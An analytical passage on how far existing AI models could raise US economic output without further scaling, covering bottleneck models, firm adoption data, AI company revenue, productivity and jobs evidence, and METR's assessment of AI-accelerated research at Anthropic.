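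An 80% time saving makes a person five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A gain of 1.8 percentage points a year adds up to 0.18 over ten years, which is what Anthropic's method would give if 11% of all wages went to tasks with that speed-up. The estimate therefore depends on very large savings in a fairly small part of the economy. Software developers alone account for 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute little.

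An 80% time saving is hard to believe as an average for finished work. The conversations don't include the time people later spend checking and correcting the results, and users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Trials have mostly found savings between 14% and 56%, and some have found losses. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, their rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, though the developers' own estimates were only slightly better, at 0.50.

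Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post on a consultancy's blog, reports that Anthropic later reduced the figure to about 1.0 percentage point a year to account for tasks that Claude fails. That adds up to about 10% over ten years, near the middle of the 5% to 18% range that the saving in hours implies.

### Why cheap tasks leave bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of costs changes, and the old share no longer shows how much a further saving is worth. This has already happened with computing. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. As computing became cheaper, people and firms spent more of their money on things that remained scarce,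 so a further fall in the price of computing adds less than it used to.

A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that limits the output of everything depending on it. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1, each task keeps the same share of spending as prices change. If σ is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Most economists in this debate choose values between 0 and 1.

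The usual formula gives total output Y from the amount x of each task:

Y = (average of x^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x. Suppose the economy has ten equally important tasks with the same number of workers on each, and x starts at 1 for all of them, so output is also 1. Now AI makes three of the tasks free and unlimited. For those three, 1/x falls to zero, so the average falls from 1 to 0.7 and output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43. The workers from those three tasks then move to the other seven, each of which gets 1.43 times as many workers as before. This multiplies output by 1.43 again, to 2.04.

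The same two steps work for any share s of tasks that becomes free. Removing those tasks multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), and moving the workers multiplies it by 1/(1 − s). Together they give

output multiple = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

When s is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, output doubles. The table shows how much this result changes with σ and with whether workers can change jobs.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
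| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.66 times | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the version in which no workers move to show how little partial automation can achieve. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Even if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18% if σ is 0.3.

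That 18% applies if the former office workers do no other work. If they could all do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, twice as many people would be doing those jobs, and by the same formula GDP would rise by almost half. Office workers can't all become electricians or nurses, so the gain would probably be between these two figures and would grow as people retrain.

The choice of σ is harder to settle. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Most studies measure how easily machines replace workers, and their estimates range from 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these studies overstate σ because they partly measure firms automating further tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from the same kind of study. If AI did 90% of all tasks, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the multiple from 27 to 100.

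### What this means for today's models

The bottleneck formula assumes that the automated tasks cost nothing, including human time. Today's models are a long way from that. On the work that employers could sensibly delegate, they save about 30% of human time, so a person gets through it about 1.4 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of all work by a factor g, and workers can move, the formula becomes

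output multiple = (1 − s + s × g^(σ−1))^(−1/(1−σ))

Anthropic's estimate of a fivefold speed-up on 11% of work implies a gain of about 19% if spending shares stay constant. The gain falls to 13% if σ is 0.5 and to 10% if σ is 0. Bottlenecks can therefore remove a third to a half of a large gain, even when AI affects only a small part of the economy.

When AI saves 30% of the time on a fifth to a half of all work, output rises by 7% to 19% if σ is 0.5 and by 7% to 18% if it is 0.3. σ makes almost no difference here because no task speeds up enough for the others to hold back output. If half of all work took no time at all, output would be four times as high with a σ of 0.5 and 2.7 times as high with a σ of 0.3. So the gain from existing models stays below a fifth mostly because they sometimes fail and their work has to be checked. Economists' disagreement about weak links makes little difference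 to that estimate.

Existing models could raise US output by about 5% to 19% once firms had fully adopted them. The low end uses the lower estimate of time saved, 5% of working hours. The whole range assumes that investment keeps up, since workers who change jobs need equipment and premises. If the stock of capital stayed fixed and labour made up 60% of costs, the gain would be about 3% to 11%. The gain would also be smaller worldwide than in the US.

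The formula also assumes there are enough copies. The US labour force is about 165 million people, so delegating a fifth to a half of its work would take 33 to 83 million AI workers. The world's chips could run roughly 10 to 100 million AI workers at the end of 2026. More chips would therefore raise output for a few years, mainly by extending the same gains to other countries. After that, extra copies would have no suitable work left.

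### A higher level or faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which makes the economy grow faster for a long time. AI of fixed ability produces only a level effect.

To double output repeatedly, AI would have to keep taking over tasks. When σ is 0.5, each doubling requires AI to take over about 29% of the tasks that people still do, so the automated share has to reach 29% for the first doubling, then 50%, 65% and 75% for the next three. An unchanged model can provide the first doubling if it is good enough, but it can't provide the second.

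Jones and Tonetti estimated how much productivity in US private business would have grown since 1950 if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for additional tasks. They found that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. As the machines improved, the tasks they did would have become almost free, but the tasks left to people would have limited output. Cheaper inference on a fixed set of tasks would face the same limit.

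The 87% is much less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks were automated in each decade, and the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths. If automation proceeded at half that pace, the minimum loss shrinks almost to nothing. With σ at 0.1, it is 57%. The result also varies a lot by industry. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of the car industry's later TFP growth but only 20% of the computer industry's, because computer makers were improving quickly in other ways.

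Growth could also stay high without further automation of tasks if AI workers were complete substitutes for people. Society could then build more labour, as it builds factories. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, people invest part of their income in more AI workers and equipment, and the additional output pays for further investment. They estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000, based on the computation of a human brain. At that cost, the model economy grows by more than 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of their income, even if technology never improves. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computation, growth that fast becomes unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

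This argument supports the claim that copies are enough only if each AI worker can do whatever a person can do. If AI can do only some tasks, the bottleneck formula puts a ceiling on output, and adding AI workers brings the economy closer to that ceiling without raising it. The number of AI workers also matters. Epoch AI noted that the 7 million OpenAI could run in 2025 would have been too few for explosive growth even if they could have replaced people entirely, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger.

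Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which people always keep some tasks. If people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output still rises a hundredfold, which would be explosive growth if it happened within a decade or two. If they keep 25% and σ is a third, output rises eightfold, which over ten years is 23% a year, short of the 30% threshold. Both cases assume far more automation than today's models can provide. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but their forecast includes decades of better AI.

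Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, models the number of AI copies separately from their ability. The computation available for running models determines the number of digital workers. The share of tasks they can do depends on effective training compute, which is the size of the largest training run adjusted for better algorithms. Automation begins at one level of effective compute and is complete at a higher one. Each tenfold increase between those levels automates the same additional share of tasks. If the upper level is 10,000 times the lower one, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks people did at the start.

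In *GATE*, extra inference can make up for some missing training, but the amount needed grows the further a task's training requirement exceeds the largest training run, and past a certain point no amount is enough. If training runs and algorithms both stopped improving, the share of automated tasks would soon stop rising, and new chips would only add AI workers to tasks that were already automated. *GATE* assumes that full automation is possible, so it can't show whether it is. By default, it also lets displaced workers move to other tasks immediately, which makes the bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do weaker than they would be in practice.

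Jones and Tonetti are more cautious about full automation. Their forecasts include one case in which machines eventually do everything, one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, all three cases look the same for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the case where 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

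Some critics consider these forecasts too low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. This criticism assumes that AI keeps improving. If AI stopped improving, even the slow forecasts of Jones and Tonetti would be too fast after the first few years, since in all of them machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

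### New tasks and reorganised work

All these calculations start from a fixed list of tasks, but cheap AI labour would change the list. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganising production around them, and that its estimate leaves such changes out. Its example of a bottleneck is a home inspector who uses AI to write reports but still has to drive to every house. A reorganised firm might ask owners to film their houses and send the inspector only to houses that still raised doubts. Inspections would then take less human time without any improvement in the AI.

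In the bottleneck formula, such changes raise s, σ or both. If reorganisation raised σ from 0.5 to 0.6, making 30% of tasks free would multiply output by 2.4 instead of 2. Firms can reorganise without better models, which is the best reason to think existing models could do more than the estimate of 5% to 19% suggests.

When tasks are complements, adding another essential task can lower output because it gives the economy one more weak link. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers moved from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor. A version of their model in which new products bring new tasks made many of the same predictions.

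Demand for additional work is unlikely to run out. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over and, given enough resources, would require no new technology. Cheap AI could provide tutoring or legal advice to people who could never afford them. Some of this value would not appear in GDP, though the missing part may be small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

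The additional work may also be worth less than the work people already do, which may partly explain why technical workers in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value. Reorganisation would matter more if it cut the time people spend on work they already value. If it raised the share of hours saved from 15%, the highest estimate, to 30%, output could rise by 43%. To achieve that with the same models, firms would have to reorganise work so that the AI fails less often or its mistakes are much easier to find.

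## How fast existing capability spreads

The estimate that existing models could raise US output by 5% to 19% assumes that every firm that could benefit has learned to use them well. In late 2026 only about a quarter of US firms used AI, and most of those used it lightly. If models stopped improving, the US would probably need 5 to 10 years to get half of the gain and 10 to 20 years to get most of it.

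### What slowed earlier technologies

The standard example is electricity in factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in US factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

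A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But the change often required a new factory, so owners whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) adds that regulation discouraged experiments with new production methods until 1914 to 1917.

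In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. The average includes many poor countries, so it is a weak guide to how long an American insurance company would need to adopt AI.

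Most of these technologies also kept improving as they spread. An electric motor was cheaper and better in 1920 than in 1890, so part of the delay came from waiting for better motors. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists continued improvement as one of three features of a general-purpose technology, along with wide use and follow-on inventions. A halt to scaling would remove most of that improvement for AI. AI might then reach its full effect sooner than electricity did, but the effect would be smaller.

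Reorganising a firm also costs money long before it pays off, and official statistics miss most of this investment. As a result, measured productivity first falls and later rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the work around a new technology. Sales fall by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. If the new methods later let 100 employees do the work of 120, measured productivity will be 20% above its starting level, because the statistics don't count the earlier work as a cost. The three economists estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would have put US productivity in 2017 at 15.9% above its official level.

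The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening, because weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are still learning to use a useful technology or that the technology does very little.

### Which obstacles apply to AI

Firms have to redesign work for AI as they did for electricity. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory owners who installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts. To get more out of agents, it has to decide which tasks to hand over, set up tests of the results and change what its employees do. It also has to give the agents access to its data, which may be scattered across old systems that the security department doesn't want an agent to read.

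Liability and regulation matter most where mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that use in such fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. Hospitals, for example, are sometimes right to be slow to trust predictive tools. One sepsis-prediction tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

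Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of drug development, where AI may well speed up discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. More copies of a model can't make patients respond to a treatment sooner. Kapoor and colleagues start from this delay and ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

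Other obstacles are much weaker for AI than they were for electricity. Firms that rent a model have no equipment to install and pay little to start, and their employees can begin on their own. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most firms are small and large ones use AI more, but many employees probably started using AI before their employers adopted it. First use should therefore spread much faster than electric motors did, but these advantages don't make it easier for firms to reorganise their work around AI.

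### How many firms use AI, and how much

Published figures for the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten because they count different things, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. The consultancy McKinsey surveys managers around the world, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its US customers paid for an AI product in a given month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also reports that, by Ramp's measure, more than half of businesses had adopted AI by September. That measure includes businesses that pay for a subscription nobody uses. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries.

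The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

| Source | Share using AI | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation |
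| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Active use, as reported by executives |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | 24.6% | Any use in the previous two weeks |

The Census Bureau's figure is the best one for the whole economy, but it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, breaks the answers down by number of employees. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is therefore well above a quarter.

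The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The broader wording raised the share answering yes from about 10% to about 18%. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order introduced for AI. The new name made little difference. In the first survey that used it, 24.2% answered yes, and in the second, 25.0% did.

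Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The share rose to between 21% and 25% from June to early November.

Most AI use is light. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. At that pace, firms would need about ten years to gain 5% and nearly forty to gain 19%. The executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so their forecast may be too low.

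*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that US adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives thought AI had already raised their firms' productivity by more than the measured gains. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

### Revenue is growing faster than the number of users

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was more than its revenue in the whole first half of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

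This is very fast growth from a small base. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but their gain would have to be about 25 times what they pay to add 5% to US output.

A halt could strain AI companies' finances while the technology was still spreading. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue grew more slowly, Anthropic might have to cancel some orders.

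### Productivity and jobs so far

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not AI does any useful work in them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. If both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. A halt that began with a loss of investment would therefore reduce growth at first, even if AI kept spreading.

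Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using AI and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July he told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. That increase would be between 3% and 10% of the gain that existing models could bring.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, doubled in 2025, and that Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the US was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, which also takes equipment into account, grew only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively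 firms used their workers and machines.

Output per hour can rise without any gain in efficiency if firms give workers more equipment. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, notes that the US saw something similar before the internet boom. A real acceleration followed that time. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half its rate between 1995 and 2004. Carollo and colleagues think the latest rise mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Their explanation fits the timing better than Brynjolfsson's.

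The effect on jobs is also unclear. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, so it would hardly show up in unemployment figures.

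AI is a possible cause, but it can't explain the beginning of the decline, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and few firms used it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse for cuts. Even if AI accounted for the whole gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be only about 1% of the US labour force.

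Few firms say AI has changed their employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives Census Bureau results for the winter of 2025–26, when 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so if all the changes happened at those firms, about a quarter of them saw some effect. The answers are noisy, though, since two years earlier more firms reported an effect (5.4%) than used AI (about 5%).

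### Slow firms or missing ability

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which it transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. On this view, if larger training runs stopped, firms would still have a great deal of unused AI capability to put to work.

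Furman similarly told Yicai that even if existing models never improved, people were using only a small part of what they can do. He says some firms have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI and haven't yet worked out how to use it. Most haven't really started, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. This mix could produce flat national productivity figures for a while. For example, if a tenth of firms gained 10%, a fifth lost 5% and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be zero.

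Patel argued the opposite in December 2025. He called slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities needed to create broad economic value. He borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately. A human-level AI should fit in even more easily, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring it would also be less risky than hiring a person, since an employer who had tested one copy would know what every other copy could do. Firms hire people all the time, so Patel expects they would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that were as good as people.

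This is a strong argument against the idea that a human-level AI worker would go unused for decades, but it gives too little weight to legal responsibility. Employment law, contracts and insurance already settle who is responsible for an employee's mistakes, and firms would have to work out much of this for AI. The argument also doesn't show that today's models are fully used. A tool can fall far short of a human worker and still have many uses that firms haven't found.

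Patel's figures also went out of date quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue at a ten-thousandth of that. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue rate of $30 billion, which is closer to a thousandth. He expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By August 2026, the two companies' combined rate had passed $100 billion without much of that progress.

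The history of the farm tractor offers some support for Patel. Rinehart cites a 2017 study by Daniel Gross of the tractor, which also seemed to spread slowly. Early tractors could do only a few jobs, and farmers who needed those jobs done bought them quickly. Other kinds of farm adopted tractors only when manufacturers built ones that could do more, though someone looking at sales alone might have attributed the slow spread to farmers' caution.

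One reader of Patel's essay replied with a counterexample from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took a lot of engineering to build, and it made Claude far more useful to programmers than a chat window had. Without such agents, Patel might have concluded that the models were useless for programming. Developers may not yet have built the equivalent for other kinds of work.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and that gap reflects a lack of ability rather than slow adoption by firms.

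### Separating spread from new ability

If the main obstacle is that firms are slow to adopt AI, people should keep finding new uses for a model long after its release, even after a better one appears. If the main obstacle is what models can't yet do, use should level off soon after each release and jump when the next model comes out.

Total use of an old model is a misleading measure of whether its capability is still spreading, because customers often switch to a newer model for work the old one already did well. The most informative customers are those who can't easily switch, such as a hospital that has approved one version, or a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. If they keep giving the same model more work, its capability is still spreading.

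Revenue from older models would also be informative, because customers who keep paying for last year's model when a better one costs about the same must find it good enough. The revenue totals that AI companies announce combine all their models, so they don't show how much comes from older ones. Services such as OpenRouter, which route customers' requests to many different models, could track this, but Carollo and colleagues note that these services' customers are unusually sophisticated.

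Until such data are available, comparing the number of firms that use AI with the money they spend gives a rough answer. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the odds (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the Census Bureau broadened its question, which implies a rise from 5.7% to 9.6%. The revenue figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and leave out Google.

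| Period | US firms using AI | Yearly growth in the odds | Yearly growth in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 3.7% to 5.7% | 1.6 times | 3.2 times (2024) |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 1.8 times | 4.7 times (2025) |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% (broader question) | 1.7 times | 8 times (early 2026, annualised) |

The number of firms using AI has followed a nearly steady curve, even though models improved far more in the second and third periods than in the first. This looks like the ordinary spread of existing capability. Revenue growth sped up as models became able to do longer tasks, which suggests that new capability contributed. Todd attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and made up a rising share of the total. This is also consistent with an effect from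 new capability, since Anthropic's programming agents had improved a great deal.

If all revenue growth in 2024 had come from the spread of existing capability, and that spread had continued at the same rate, it would account for three quarters of revenue growth in 2025 and a little over half in early 2026, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are generous estimates of spread's contribution, because models also improved during 2024.

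Older models provide evidence of both slow and fast adoption. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, and for over two years businesses used it mainly for advertising copy and other short texts. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series and reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Programmers had been able to use closely related models for months, but widespread use came only after OpenAI added a free chat window and some further training. This supports Mollick's view that better interfaces can let people use abilities that models already have.

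ChatGPT's popularity did not quickly turn into business use. Ten months after its release, only 3.7% of US firms used any kind of AI to produce goods or services. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and remained close to the best available model for over a year, but the share was still below 6% in September 2024. Nobody has found a clear effect of either model on national productivity. Both were in use for only a few years, so this evidence doesn't show what firms could have done with them over ten years.

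### How long a halted technology would take to spread

The steady growth in the odds gives a way to project the spread of existing models:

odds after t years = odds now × 1.65^t

With 24.6% of firms using AI, the odds that a firm uses it are about 0.33. The odds would reach 1, or half of all firms, in a little over two years, and 9, or 90% of firms, in between six and seven years. But these figures count any use, including an employee asking a chatbot to improve an email. Furman's guess that 10% of firms have learned to use AI well is a better starting point for estimating the economic gain.

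| What spreads | Years until half of firms | Years until 90% of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any use, at the recent pace | 2 | 7 |
| Productive use, at the same pace | 4 | 9 |
| Productive use, at half that pace | 9 | 18 |

Productive use probably spreads more slowly than first use, because reorganising a firm takes longer than buying a subscription. The estimate here is 5 to 10 years for half of the gain and 10 to 20 for most of it, including some extra time for heavily regulated work. Mollick also allows 5 to 10 years for each industry. The upper end, 20 years from late 2026, would be 24 years after ChatGPT's release. US factories needed about 40 years after the first power stations to make productive use of electricity, and the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 began about 24 years after the first microprocessor.

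A halt to larger training runs would change the pace of adoption in ways that are hard to predict. Firms would no longer have a reason to wait for the next model, but doubtful firms would not be won over by a better one, and prices would fall more slowly. All the data on the pace of adoption come from years when models were improving quickly, so adoption may be slower after a halt than it was in those years.

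A gain of 5% to 19% spread over 10 to 20 years would add 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth. Furman's preferred forecast is that labour productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. That increase of about one point is near the middle of the range, though he does not assume that models stop improving. Poorer countries would probably take longer to adopt AI, as they did with most of the technologies Comin and Hobijn studied.

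## Whether existing models could automate research

A gain of 5% to 19% over 10 to 20 years falls well short of an industrial revolution. Research is the most plausible way for copies of existing AI to do much more than that, because few people do it and everyone can use the results. An AI lawyer that reviews a contract helps one client, but if AI researchers found a way to run models with half the computing power, the chips that could support 10 to 100 million AI workers would support 20 to 200 million.

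Whether existing models could automate research depends on whether they are good enough at it, because there are easily enough copies. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of people, so 1% of even the lower estimate, or 100,000 AI workers, would outnumber the researchers at any of them.

### Why ability might not stay fixed

If existing models can improve AI algorithms, AI will keep getting better even if training runs stop growing. A company could use its models to find a better algorithm, train a stronger model with the same amount of computation, and put copies of that model to work on the next improvement. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says this might eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, but that "we are not there yet".

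This makes the original claim partly circular. If copies of existing models automated AI research, better models would soon replace them, and nobody would find out what the existing ones could have done for the economy. Supporters of the claim could then say they had been right because nobody needed a larger training run, while critics could point out that stronger systems caused most of the economic change.

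Under the strictest halt, where nobody trains a model again, automated AI researchers can't start a loop of training better models to continue their research. They could still improve scaffolds and make inference cheaper, and other copies could work on other sciences.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

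METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
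| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic without AI's help would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute was still growing, so the assessment doesn't show what AI could achieve if that growth stopped.

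Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. It acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

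Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a document released to the public in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up at just below two times, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

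The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the jump in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025.

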